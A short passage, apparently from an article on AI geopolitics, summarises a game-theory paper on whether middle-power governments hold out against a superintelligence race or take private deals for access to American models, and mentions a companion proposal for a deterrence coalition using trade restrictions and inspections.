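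The paper isn't a forecast, because its conclusions depend on strong assumptions about how fast AI will advance and how decisive it will be. It also doesn't rule out collective pressure. In a companion paper, Amadori and colleagues propose that middle powers form a coalition that uses trade restrictions and inspections to deter the development of superintelligence. Joining would require several countries to confront the power that defends them.

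Governments might hold out if they came to believe that the race threatened their survival. Good access to American models would do little to make up for a war or for AI that nobody controls. In the payoff table, holding out becomes stable once a private deal is worth less than 6, but each government would still have to trust the other to hold out too.
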